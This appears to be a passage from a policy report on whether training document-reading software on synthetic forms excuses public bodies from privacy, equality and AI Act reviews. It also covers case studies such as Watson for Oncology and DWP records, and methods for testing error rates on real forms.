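Testing on real forms, unlike testing on rendered ones, involves personal data, and staff sometimes assume that privacy law forbids it. The Court of Justice considered a similar question in 2022, in a case about the Hungarian internet provider Digi, which had copied customers' records into a database for testing and fixing errors. The court held that a company may use records this way if the testing is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Digi got into difficulty because it kept the copy after it had finished using it.

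The benefits office could make a good argument that testing its software on real forms is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, because claimants send in forms so that the office can read them correctly, and the test checks whether the software does. The office would have to restrict access to the test forms and delete them when it no longer needed them. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation, often cited against such tests, requires data to be adequate for the purpose as well as limited to what is necessary. Five thousand rendered forms are not adequate for testing how the software reads handwriting affected by a tremor.

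Testing for bias can require more sensitive information. To compare error rates for claimants with and without Parkinson's disease, the office has to know who has the disease, which is special-category data. Age and sex are not special categories, so the office could compare older and younger claimants without an Article 9 exception. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 also allows organisations to process some sensitive data, including data on health and ethnic origin, to monitor equality of treatment.

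The EU's AI Act gives a similar permission. It originally covered only the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them and put them on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems. Its preamble gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences, where bias could stop some groups from getting one.

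The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that an organisation may process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary to address bias and anonymised or synthetic data can't achieve the same aim. The law firm DLA Piper says an organisation must meet all the conditions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists further conditions, including access controls, limits on sharing and timely deletion.

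The synthetic-data condition requires organisations to consider synthetic data first, but it favours synthetic bias tests only where they would work. A test on invented handwriting can't show how the software treats real people with a tremor. An office that explains this in writing should have a strong case for using real data. It might not need special-category data for other questions, such as whether the software reads faint ink as well as dark ink.

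Orrick adds that the amendment doesn't require anyone to look for bias. Any duty to test has to come from another rule. But an office that uses a form reader can no longer excuse not testing by saying that EU law gives it no way to access the necessary data.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor must normally use historical data, which comes from employers' actual use of the software. If there is too little for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rules define as any data that isn't historical. This definition leaves room for synthetic records. If the auditor uses test data, the published summary must explain why they didn't use historical data and how they obtained or generated the test data.

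These rules allow synthetic data in a bias review, which is sensible for a new tool that nobody has used yet. The allowance is also suitably limited, because the audit still takes place and readers can see what kind of data it used. However, the rules apply only to hiring and promotion, so the benefits office could not rely on them even if it were in New York.

### Use: the impact assessment

The office processes personal data when it scans a claimant's form and the software reads it. Article 35 requires a DPIA before any type of processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The article refers to the processing, its purposes and its context, so training the software on synthetic data doesn't remove the duty when the scanned forms name real people.

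The EDPB reached the equivalent conclusion about AI models in Opinion 28/2024. If a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data and then makes the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation as such. But, as TechRepublic reported, it still applies to any personal data processed afterwards. By the same reasoning, training a model on synthetic data would not exempt the personal data it later processes.

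A DPIA is required only when the risk is high, so not every system that reads forms needs one. An archive that transcribes the minutes of nineteenth-century meetings wouldn't, for example. Regulators use a list of nine warning signs and generally expect a DPIA when two are present. The benefits office has at least three, because it handles health information, on a large scale, about people who may be vulnerable. Its use of new technology could be a fourth.

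One DPIA can cover several similar operations, so if the office has already assessed how it handles claims, that assessment may extend to the software. But Article 35 also requires a review, where necessary, at least when the risk changes, and replacing clerks with software that misreads some people's handwriting changes the risk. Another exemption applies if lawmakers assessed the impact of the processing when they passed the law it is based on. Like the other exemptions, this one does not depend on the training data.

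Training on synthetic data lowers the risk of a leak from the training data. It may also raise the risk of errors in use, or at least leave the office less sure how many there are. These effects differ from what the official assumed, and a DPIA should record both.

A DPIA has to consider risks to people's rights and freedoms, including financial loss and discrimination as well as leaks. It should therefore cover the risk that someone loses their benefits because the software misreads their income. However, Article 35 doesn't require the office to measure the software's error rate.

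The GDPR's accuracy principle applies more directly to the failure. It requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, and the accountability principle requires them to be able to show that they comply. When the software reads a 1 as a 7 in the income box, it creates an inaccurate record about a real person. An office that has never compared the software's output with correctly transcribed real forms would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps. Both principles apply even when the processing isn't risky enough to need a DPIA.

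### Use: the equality duty

The official also skipped the bias review because the claimants in the training forms were invented. In Great Britain, the public sector equality duty makes this a mistake. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard", in everything they do, to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. Protected characteristics include age, disability and race. The duty concerns the people a decision affects, so it applies to real claimants even if the claimants in the training forms were invented.

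The Court of Appeal applied the duty to an AI system in 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged South Wales Police's trial of live face recognition. The manufacturer, citing commercial reasons, refused to reveal what faces it had used to train the software. The court accepted that the refusal might be understandable, but held that it didn't enable the force to meet its own duty. The force had never tried to find out, directly or through an independent check, whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex. The court also found fault with the force's DPIA.

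The force lost on this point because it hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though the judges didn't find that it was. By the same reasoning, "the training data was synthetic" would be no better an answer than "the training data is confidential", because neither shows how the software treats the people it is used on.

The ruling concerned live face recognition, which was new and controversial. A court would probably accept a smaller inquiry for software that transcribes forms, particularly if a clerk checks each field against the scan. The duty requires a public body to consider the effects on different groups, but not to achieve equal error rates or produce a document called a bias review. An office could comply by testing a modest sample of real forms from older and disabled claimants, considering the results and keeping a record.

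This duty mostly doesn't apply to private companies, but the Equality Act's ban on indirect discrimination does. If an insurer's software puts disabled customers at a particular disadvantage, the insurer must show that using it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A customer could bring a claim without knowing how the supplier trained the software.

### The AI Act's rules on data quality

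If the office were in an EU country, the AI Act might apply too. Its Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and must reflect the setting where the system will work. The provider must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination.

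These duties cover synthetic data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the amended Act, shows that the Act still defines training data by how it is used, so a rendered form with an invented claimant counts as training data just as a real form does.

Under Article 10, if developers build a high-risk system without training a model, for instance by writing out all the decision rules themselves, only the testing data has to meet the article's standards. Software trained only on synthetic examples doesn't qualify for this lighter rule, because training on synthetic examples is still training. Even if it did qualify, its testing data would have to be representative, and data without handwriting doesn't represent an office where many claimants write by hand.

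Article 10 doesn't forbid synthetic data, but it is less clear how a supplier can prove that the data is representative enough. Someone has to compare the rendered forms with the real forms that arrive, so a supplier that has never seen a completed form would find it very hard to meet the requirement alone. Technical standards should eventually explain how to comply, but they have been delayed, and the European Union gave those delays as one reason for amending the Act.

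The July amendment therefore also postponed the rules. According to AKOS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU laws, such as medical devices and machinery. Until the relevant date, a supplier has no enforceable duty under Article 10, but the GDPR and anti-discrimination law already apply.

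Article 10 may not apply to a simple form reader. The Act exempts systems in the Annex III areas that perform only a narrow procedural task and don't pose a significant risk, and its preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. Software that only copies a claimant's answers into a database fits that description well. The exemption would not cover software that also scored claims or recommended which to reject, and it never covers systems that profile people. A provider relying on the exemption must document why it applies before selling the system, a requirement the European Union kept when it simplified the registration rules.

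This exemption deserves more attention than the one the official imagined. It rests on the assumption that copying tasks do little harm, which is reasonable when the software copies accurately. But software that misreads 20 percent of the characters written by claimants with a tremor could affect who receives benefits, even though it makes no decisions. A provider that had tested only on rendered forms might claim the exemption in good faith, because its test results would have given it no reason to think the risk was significant.

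The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. According to Lawgent, Korff sees no justification for that exclusion. He also argues that allowing the use of sensitive data to counter bias weakens privacy rules where people need them most. His concern is reasonable, but without some access to sensitive data, an office can't tell whether its software fails disabled claimants more often than others. A small, voluntary sample of forms would partly address both concerns.

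### Which exemptions are real

The table sorts the reasons that an official or supplier might give for skipping a check.

| Reason | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Our generator used blank forms and invented people, so building it needed no DPIA | Real | No personal data at that stage, unless someone supplied handwriting |
| Our fitted generator's output is anonymous | Unsettled | Depends on the holder, the setting and the evidence; the EDPB's guidance is a draft |
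| We trained on synthetic data, so using the software needs no DPIA | Misreading | The duty depends on the risk of reading real forms |
| Invented claimants have no ethnicity or disability, so a bias review isn't applicable | Misreading | In Britain, the equality duty protects the real claimants |
| Privacy law forbids us to test on real forms | Misreading | The law sets conditions for such tests |
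| A synthetic test is representative enough for the AI Act | Unsettled | The Act allows synthetic data, but the technical standards are late |
| Our software only copies answers into a database, so Article 10 doesn't apply | Real for many form readers | Depends on the software's task and risk, whatever its training data |
| The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet | Real | Until 2 December 2027 for benefits decisions |

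## Deployed systems and public records: what has been observed

There is very little public evidence on whether real organisations make the same mistakes as the invented benefits office. The closest case is form-reading software at Scotland's benefits agency, Social Security Scotland. The agency did no fairness or equality assessment of the software, partly because it had not been trained on personal data. But the agency did not say that the training data was synthetic, and it had set no benchmark for judging whether the software worked well. The best-known failure of a system trained on made-up cases, IBM's Watson for Oncology, became public because journalists obtained internal documents.

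### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients. IBM agreed in 2012 to train it with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The medical news site STAT later saw parts of two internal presentations that Andrew Norden, a senior doctor at IBM, gave in 2017. According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples" of unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In one, the software recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that carries a warning about fatal bleeding, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding.

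The presentations attributed the problems mostly to the software's training. Doctors at the hospital and IBM engineers had invented patients, and the doctors had chosen a treatment for each. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and only one or two doctors trained the software for each cancer type. Norden noted that nobody had used statistics to decide how many cases the software needed.

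Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came from a system test and never reached a real patient. The documents did not mention harm to any patient. The hospital also defended the use of synthetic cases. It said the developers had started with historical records, but IBM found synthetic cases more suitable because standards of care were changing so fast. Synthetic cases could also include "diverse treatment options" instead of only what past patients had received. This argument is reasonable, since software trained on old records would tend to recommend old treatments.

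In *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, Morris (2018) wrote that IBM had told Fortune the report was not "an accurate or timely representation". The company said it had released 11 updates in a year and that its oncology and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. The patient count reflects how widely doctors used the products, but neither figure measures how often the advice was right.

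The case doesn't show that synthetic data caused the bad advice. A system trained on 106 real patients would also have missed a lot. Real records from Memorial Sloan Kettering would still have taught the software that hospital's preferences, which sometimes departed from national guidelines. They also would not have helped the doctors abroad who complained that the advice didn't suit their patients. Norden suggested, among other remedies, basing the recommendations on standard guidelines, which would have required no patient records. The training cases were also unusual for synthetic data because people wrote them one at a time instead of generating them with a program. To isolate the effect of synthetic data, IBM would have had to train a second version on the same number of real cases, labelled by the same doctors, and compare the two.

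Watson is better evidence that weak testing can hide a failure. IBM and its partners had published studies of how often the software agreed with oncologists. One of the presentations said the design of these studies "makes negative findings unlikely". Norden also warned that a rigorous study could embarrass IBM and damage its business, because IBM was already selling the product. A company selling a system trained on real data could have the same incentive to avoid rigorous testing.

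IBM also didn't use synthetic data as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. Its executives told customers that the software had learned from real patients, and one said in 2018 that it had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data". A hospital that believed this could hardly have used synthetic data as a reason to skip a review.

### What UK government bodies must publish

Transparency records should be a better source than leaks, because public bodies write them about ordinary systems as well as scandals. In February 2024 the UK government made the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* mandatory for central government. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to departments and to agencies that provide public services or regularly deal with the public. Councils and other public bodies can publish records voluntarily.

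A tool in a pilot or in full use needs a record if it either significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts with the public directly. The officials who wrote the standard had considered the benefits office's problem, as their example about handwriting on application forms shows.

The template covers performance, bias and impact assessments, as well as the size and purpose of each data set, such as training or testing. But it has no separate question about whether the data is synthetic or whether anyone tested the tool on real inputs.

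The guidance includes a fictional record for a school admissions tool, in which the council sets a minimum fairness score of 0.85 for sex and religion and publishes graphs of the results. A real record can contain much less. Officials check each record for plain language and completeness before publishing it, but according to the guidance, this is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself".

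*Document type*, an index page on the government's website, counts 155 records. The public list, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, describes each tool in about a sentence. The summaries mostly cover what the tools do, so anyone looking for mentions of synthetic training data has to open the individual records.

### A letter reader built with synthetic data

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs many of the UK's benefits, uses software to read about 25,000 scanned letters a day. Most are written in people's own words instead of on a DWP form. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, the software converts handwriting and print to text, removes personal details, and flags people who may need urgent help, such as those who mention suicide or domestic abuse. It sorts the remaining letters by topic. Staff look at the flagged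 letters and decide what to do, and the software plays no part in deciding who gets a benefit.

DWP built both functions with synthetic data. It used a pretrained language model that can sort text into categories without examples of each one, so much of the work was testing the model and adjusting its settings. The developers used at least 15 synthetic documents per category, some publicly available examples, and two real letters with the personal details removed. DWP reports that the model performed "without failure" on the test data.

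Even if that means the model made no mistakes, the test was very small. A model that misclassified 18 percent of such documents would still get 15 out of 15 right about one time in 20. A model that failed on half of all real letters would get two out of two right one time in four. At 25,000 letters a day, a 1 percent error rate would affect 250 letters.

DWP went further than the invented benefits office by checking the software on real post. After putting it into a controlled live environment, staff reviewed its output every day and adjusted the thresholds at which it flagged a letter. DWP says that precision, the share of flagged letters that deserved a flag, improved, but precision doesn't measure how many urgent letters the software missed. DWP says it also measured recall, which is the share of urgent letters the software flagged. The record contains no scores for either measure, and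 none for handwritten letters separately. The usual casework continues alongside the software, so an unflagged letter still reaches someone who can read it.

The record lists a DPIA, an equality analysis, an internal audit and an external assessment. In a slide presentation about the same software, DWP also listed "model bias" among the things it had reviewed and approved. This is evidence against the idea that organisations using synthetic data automatically skip their reviews. However, the record includes no findings from the equality analysis, so readers can't tell whether anyone compared the software's errors for people with clear handwriting and people with shaky handwriting.

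Some of DWP's answers resemble the invented official's "no personal data used". DWP answered "None" when asked about sensitive attributes in the letters that the software reads in daily use, because it removes personal details first. But the software has to read each letter to find the details to remove, and it then searches the text for signs of problems such as mental illness, which is information about someone's health even without a name.

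The record is also unclear about where the synthetic data came from. DWP says in one field that developers based the data for the vulnerability scanner on dummy letters, and in another that they based the data for both functions on real letters with personal details removed. Only data based on real letters could leak information about claimants.

### A record with almost no technical information

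DWP also uses software to extract addresses and reference numbers from about 5,000 child maintenance letters a month that the post office could not deliver. DWP's *CMG Return Letters processing* lists a completed DPIA and equality analysis, but DWP answered "N/A" to the question about performance and to all 11 questions about the source data. A reader can't tell whether the developers used real letters, synthetic ones or no training data of their own.

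The DPIA identified the most relevant risk, that the software might extract the wrong address. The main safeguard it records is that a person reviews any letter from which the software can't extract an address. That would catch an illegible address, but if the software reads "17 Mill Road" as "11 Mill Road", it has still extracted an address, so this safeguard wouldn't send the letter for review.

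Neither DWP record shows that the department skipped a review because the data was synthetic. Both list the reviews that the invented office left out but lack the error rates that would show whether the software works.

### A form reader without a fairness assessment

Social Security Scotland uses software called AI Document Understanding to extract information from PDF application forms. In August 2025 someone asked the agency for any fairness, algorithmic or equality impact assessments of the software. The agency replied that it had none because the system "is not user facing and it is not trained on personally identifiable information", and concluded that there was "no requirement" for them (Social Security Scotland, *Bias and fairness assessments regarding the AI Document Understanding system*, 2025).

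The agency's project team considered whether it needed an equality impact assessment and completed a declaration that it did not. The agency also said it did not need to ask outside bodies about discrimination, because the system did not consider any "personal attributes".

This is very close to the invented official's reasoning. Applicants never operate the software, but it reads their forms, and the lack of personal data in its training doesn't show how well it reads forms from disabled people. The equality duty concerns the people affected, so the training data was a poor reason for skipping the assessment. The agency might have had better reasons, such as staff checking every extracted field, but it did not give them in this reply.

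The case still doesn't prove the suspicion about synthetic data. "Not trained on personally identifiable information" could describe synthetic forms, real forms with the names removed, or a commercial text reader that the agency never trained. The request also didn't ask for a DPIA, so the reply doesn't show whether the agency completed one. The PDFs might contain mostly typed text, which would make handwriting a minor problem.

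Social Security Scotland said in *AI performance evaluation and system impact* that it had used "no formal targets or benchmarks" to judge the software's success. Its *AI complaints, errors and incident logs* lists three PDFs that the software could not read and 80 items with a problem extracting fields from an application form.

We can't calculate the error rate from those 83 items without knowing how many forms the system processed. More importantly, the system detected a problem in each of them. A plausible misreading triggers no warning, so the most harmful errors may be missing from the log.

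### Tools that need no record

Some document-reading tools fall outside the UK standard. Extract, a government tool, turns scanned planning documents into structured data and can read handwritten notes. In *A note on the technology*, written when councils were trying Extract in research sessions, Digital Land described the tool as exempt from a transparency record because it did not support a decision affecting the public. In June 2026 the government announced that Extract was available to every council in England.

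A tool may have been tested even if its record is missing. MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026) says that for some documents Extract can do in two minutes what takes an officer up to two hours. The published *Extract evaluation* more modestly estimates that the tool could cut the total time councils spend creating digital records by 40 to 55 percent. The evaluation is more useful to a council than a transparency record with "N/A" in the performance field.

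The Dutch register includes some tools that the UK would probably leave out. For example, the Dutch National Archives has published an entry for Loghi, which transcribes handwritten and printed archive documents, and the entry lists a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

Records can also omit information that a public body could refuse to release under freedom-of-information law. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, a study of freedom-of-information requests to DWP, found that people who accepted the department's initial refusal saw less than those who complained to the regulator. What the public knows about a system therefore depends partly on how persistent requesters are. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch objects that officials treated even the scale of algorithmic bias as too sensitive to publish.

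In *AI and the Public Sector*, a policy paper for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that public-sector AI systems "are not subject to meaningful scrutiny". He cites more than 1,500 AI contracts with a reported value of £3.35 billion. There are about ten times as many contracts as transparency records, but this ratio can't be used to work out the share of systems without a record, because a contract might pay for computing capacity, several tools or none that affect the public, and many public bodies have no duty to publish. DWP's equality analyses show that at least some systems have been reviewed, although the public can't judge how good the reviews were.

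### Disclosure of training data

Other disclosure rules do cover synthetic data. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether any of it is synthetic. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such summaries are too vague and leave out why developers chose the data. OpenAI's summary, for example, lists synthetic data alongside public web pages, licensed data and data from users. Orr adds that nobody can tell from these summaries whether a data set puts some groups at a disadvantage.

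The criticism applies to document readers too. A benefits office couldn't tell from the statement "we used synthetic data" how the supplier made the data, or whether the supplier had considered people with tremors when choosing the handwriting. If the supplier had built its software on a large general-purpose model, the office would also have to rely on the model developer's vague summary.

Orr wants developers to explain how and why they made their choices. That would help people challenge those choices, but it would not show whether the software works. A supplier could explain why it chose 800 handwriting fonts, and the office still wouldn't know how many real forms the software misreads. A single error rate on real handwriting would be more useful for that than a complete history of the training data.

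### Why few reported failures do not mean few failures

For a failure to appear in public, someone has to notice it, write it down and publish it. Suppose that 200 offices use form readers and that 40 of the systems do very badly on some group's forms. If one office in ten tests its system on real forms from each group, and a quarter of those that find a problem publish it, the public will hear of one case on average:

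40 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 1

Now suppose that only four of the 200 systems do badly, but every office tests its system. With the same share publishing, the public again hears of one case:

4 × 1.00 × 0.25 = 1

One published case is equally consistent with a failure rate of 20 percent or 2 percent. Counting cases can also make the most careful organisations look the worst, because an office that never tests finds no failures to report.

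Defenders of synthetic-only training can fairly argue that claimants and staff would notice obvious failures in these systems. If DWP's software had produced gibberish from most handwritten letters, the staff who reviewed its output every day would probably have seen it. People are much less likely to notice an income that is wrong but plausible, or an urgent letter filed under "change of address". Errors that mainly affect a small group are even harder to notice, because each clerk may see only a few of them.

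Skipped reviews are also hard to count, because the UK template has organisations list the assessments they have completed but not their reasons for leaving any out. The Scottish agency's reasoning became public only because someone requested the assessments by name. The published records don't show whether officials elsewhere have reasoned the same way.

Even a well-documented failure would not show that synthetic data was the cause. Investigators would need to compare the system with a similar one trained on real data, which an office that buys only one form reader doesn't have. The controlled experiments are therefore better evidence about causes, but they can't show how often offices deploy systems with these faults.

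Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes mandatory incident reports and regular audits of systems in use. Incident reports would publicize more of the failures that people have already noticed. To find incomes that are wrong but plausible, auditors would have to compare what the software extracted with what claimants wrote.

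## Validation practices that can reveal the failures

An office can check its software before launch, without waiting for auditors, by comparing what the software extracts from a few hundred real forms with correct transcriptions of what claimants wrote. The method is the same whether the supplier trained the software on real forms or rendered ones. Much of it dates from the 1990s, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested software for reading handwritten tax and census forms.

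### Choosing and transcribing real forms

The office first draws forms at random from everything that arrives over several weeks, including those that staff struggle to read. Leaving out the messy ones can lead a buyer to expect far too much from a new product. Wilson, Geist and colleagues (1996), in *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems*, compared two commercial readers on digits written by 700 people. On a cleaned set, without the 8 percent of images that were ambiguous or faulty, the newer reader made little more than half as many errors as the older one. When each reader could reject the 15 percent of digits with its lowest confidence scores, the newer one made about an eighth as many. On the full set, its advantage shrank to as little as 19 percent fewer errors, because the main difficulty there was finding the boxes on the page.

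Staff then sort the sample into strata before anyone sees the software's results. For claim forms, the strata might be typed, scanned, photographed, handwritten and atypical, where atypical covers notes in the margin or answers that run across several boxes. A form can be both handwritten and photographed, so staff should record how the claimant filled it in separately from how it reached the office.

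Two clerks transcribe each form independently, and a third settles any disagreement, as was done for NIST's census test. The clerks should see the whole answer, because many handwritten characters are ambiguous on their own, but not the software's reading, which could influence them. The office also has to decide whether the clerks should record what the claimant wrote or what the claimant meant. Wilson and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "poeple". The exact letters matter in a surname but probably not in a job description.

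A program can then compare the transcriptions with the software's output. Garris (1993) explains in *Methods for Evaluating the Performance of Systems Intended to Recognize Characters* why people shouldn't make this comparison by eye. NIST's software read 2,100 forms in about four hours, but a technician spent six months inspecting the results.

Transcription takes the most time. If a form takes five minutes, transcribing 300 forms twice takes 50 hours. An office that already types in its claims has one transcription of every form, although its clerks may have corrected claimants' mistakes as they typed.

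### Scoring fields instead of characters

The character error rate (CER) misleads because it gives every character equal weight. Suppose the software misreads one character on a 400-character form, turning an income of £12,400 into £72,400. The CER is 0.25 percent, but the claimant may lose the benefit. If the software gets ten letters wrong in a job description on another form of the same length, the CER is ten times as high, but the decision doesn't change.

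The field error rate is the share of fields with at least one wrong, missing or extra character. It is usually much higher than the CER, because a long field offers more chances to make a mistake. If the software reads each digit correctly with probability q, and the errors are independent, then

P(a field of k digits is entirely correct) = qᵏ

NIST's own reader got 96.3 percent of handwritten digits right but only 86 percent of fields, which averaged about 4.6 digits each. The formula predicts that 84 percent of fields would be correct. The true figure was slightly higher because errors tended to cluster in the same fields.

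The gap between groups of writers also grows when accuracy is measured by field rather than by digit. On one batch of forms, from 500 people whose writing NIST already knew was harder to read, the software got 93.7 percent of digits right, 2.6 points below the overall figure, but only 77.5 percent of fields, 8.5 points below.

Microsoft makes a similar point in its transparency note for Azure AI Content Understanding, a service that extracts information from documents. Two wrong words out of 30 give a word error rate of about 7 percent. If the 30 words make up ten names and the two errors are in different names, 20 percent of the names are wrong.

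The field error rate also has a weakness. Wilson and colleagues note that it treats a ten-letter word with one wrong letter the same as one with ten wrong letters. A benefits office should therefore list the fields where any mistake could change a claim, such as income, dates and bank details. The most useful single figure for the office is probably the share of forms with a mistake in at least one of these fields.

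### Sending uncertain fields to staff

Many readers attach a confidence value between 0 and 1 to each answer. The office can set a threshold and have staff type in every answer below it, which NIST calls rejection. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among the accepted answers but gives staff more to type, so testers plot the error rate against the share rejected. NIST's reader misread nearly 4 percent of digits when it rejected none, and about 1.2 percent of the rest when it rejected the least certain 15 percent. If the error rate barely falls as rejections rise, the confidence values are useless, because the software is in effect rejecting answers at random.

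Garris sorts the answers into four groups. In this invented example, software reads the income field on 1,000 forms.

| | Read correctly | Read incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 840 | 10 |
| Rejected and sent to staff | 110 | 40 |

The software misread 50 incomes. Staff have the chance to correct 40 of them, and they also retype 110 that were already right. The other ten misread incomes go straight into claimants' records. These ten are 1.2 percent of the accepted answers, and the office can find them only by checking accepted answers against the forms.

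Developers also have to use real forms to choose the threshold. In the Thales experiment on acoustic images, a model probably did badly on real images because its threshold was chosen with synthetic data. Wilson and colleagues recommend two separate samples that both represent the real work, one for training the system and one for choosing the threshold. They warn that without these samples, errors can be unexpectedly high in use even after a threshold test predicted success. A team that trained on rendered forms should keep another real sample for the final score, because a system tends to look better on the forms its developers used to adjust it.

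Microsoft advises customers to run a pilot before choosing a confidence threshold, and gives 0.80 as an example. It defines a confidence value of 0.80 as an estimate that the service gets such a word right 80 times in 100, so answers just above that threshold would be wrong almost one time in five. Most accepted answers would have higher values, but 0.80 still looks too low for an income box. The office should also check that a given value reflects the same accuracy for handwriting as for print.

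### How many forms are enough

If a test finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. Suppose a share p of all forms contains an error. The chance that n randomly chosen forms contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

They can then say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below p. For most sample sizes, p is close to 3 divided by n.

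| Forms tested, with no errors | Highest error rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An office that tests 300 real forms and finds no errors can estimate that the overall error rate is below about 1 percent. But if only 15 of those forms are handwritten, the upper limit on the error rate for handwriting is about 18 percent. To bring that limit down to 1 percent, the office needs to test 299 handwritten forms and find no errors. If it finds one error, it needs 473 forms, and if it finds two, 628.

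When 5 percent of forms are handwritten, a simple random sample would have to include about 6,000 forms to yield 299 handwritten ones. Drawing a separate random sample from each stratum requires far fewer forms. When the office calculates the overall error rate, it must then weight each stratum by its share of the real intake, or the extra handwritten forms will inflate the rate.

Large failures are much easier to find. If the software spoils a fifth of handwritten forms, a sample of 15 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one spoiled form. If 20 out of 100 handwritten forms fail, the true failure rate is probably between 13 and 29 percent, which is precise enough to stop a launch. A small real sample is therefore worth having, provided nobody treats a clean result as proof that the software is safe.

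Several fields from one claimant don't count as separate tests of handwriting. If 15 claimants each fill in a form with 20 boxes, the sample has 300 boxes but only 15 people's handwriting.

Better software needs bigger tests because, as Wilson and colleagues observe, a perfect score shows almost nothing about a reader except that the sample was easy for it.

### Comparing groups of people

A bias review needs the same scores broken down by group of claimants. The office already has everyone's age from the form. It could invite claimants to say whether they have a disability and which script they first learned to write.

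Comparing groups requires large samples. Suppose the software spoils 5 percent of younger claimants' forms and 10 percent of older claimants'. With 200 forms from each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points either way, so the office couldn't be sure the groups differed. It would need about 430 forms from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The office may never collect that many from a small group, such as people with a tremor, but it can still examine every form it has and describe what went wrong.

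The office should compare the groups both overall and within each stratum. If older people write by hand more often, they could face more errors even though the software reads everyone's handwriting equally well. The overall figures show what claimants experience, and the figures for each stratum help explain why.

### Before and after launch

A test on stored forms can miss problems that arise in daily work, such as pages in the wrong order or a new scanner. Before relying on the software, the office can run it alongside the existing process for a few weeks. Clerks type in the claims as usual and the software reads the same forms, but the office uses only the clerks' entries.

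Someone must then review every disagreement, because the clerk may be wrong. Census staff who typed in answers from the 1990 US census made a mistake in 8.5 percent of the fields that NIST used for comparison. The fair standard for new software is therefore the current process rather than perfection. A parallel run misses cases where the clerk and the software make the same mistake, and it saves no labour while it lasts.

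After launch, staff still see the rejected answers, but nobody checks the accepted ones unless the office arranges it. Each month, the office could pick accepted forms at random and have clerks transcribe them without seeing the software's output. If 5 percent were wrong, sixty handwritten forms a month would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, and five months of samples would reach the 300 needed for a much tighter limit. This works only if the software and the form stay the same, and a change to either calls for a fresh test. Wilson and colleagues similarly include regular recalibration as the last step of their procedure.

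### Testing on real forms without giving up privacy

Testing on real forms requires much less personal data than training on them, though supporters of synthetic-only training can still object that it brings back data the project set out to avoid. An office that trains on 100,000 rendered forms and tests on 600 real ones keeps most of the privacy benefit. It can also choose among several kinds of test data.

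| Test data | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A small real sample, deleted after testing | Transcription and strict control of access | Rare problems, and any that appear after the test |
| Real forms in a secure research environment | Setting it up, and slower repairs | Rare problems, if the sample is small |
| Forms from claimants who consent | Finding people and recording their consent | Claimants who don't reply |
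| Volunteers with invented details | Recruitment and perhaps a small reward | The pressures and complications of a real claim |
| Public handwriting collections | Very little | The office's own form and its own claimants |

The supplier sends its software into a secure environment and receives only the scores. Its engineers never see a claimant's form, which protects privacy but makes errors harder to fix. Staff can help by describing the failures, for example "misses the second line when an address runs over".

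Testing only on forms from people who consent could also make the software look better than it is. People who find forms difficult may be the least likely to answer another letter from the office, and their forms may be the ones the software reads worst.

Volunteers can provide real handwriting without real claims. NIST produced a set of 5,595 US tax forms filled in by hand with computer-generated details. For the comparison of two commercial readers, 1,200 volunteers filled in forms, encouraged by something like a prize draw. Even on this simple task, four forms had the digits 1 to 9 in the boxes meant for 0 to 8, a mistake that a rendering program would make only if its developer had thought of it. Volunteers are a good way to find problems early, but an office that tests only on their forms still doesn't know its error rate on real claims.

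If the office uses real forms, it should cover the test in a DPIA, either a separate one or the one for the software. The DPIA would record how many forms the test needs, why synthetic ones can't answer the question, who may see the forms, and when staff will delete them. This is mainly paperwork, but it gives staff written authority to run the test that will find any misread forms.

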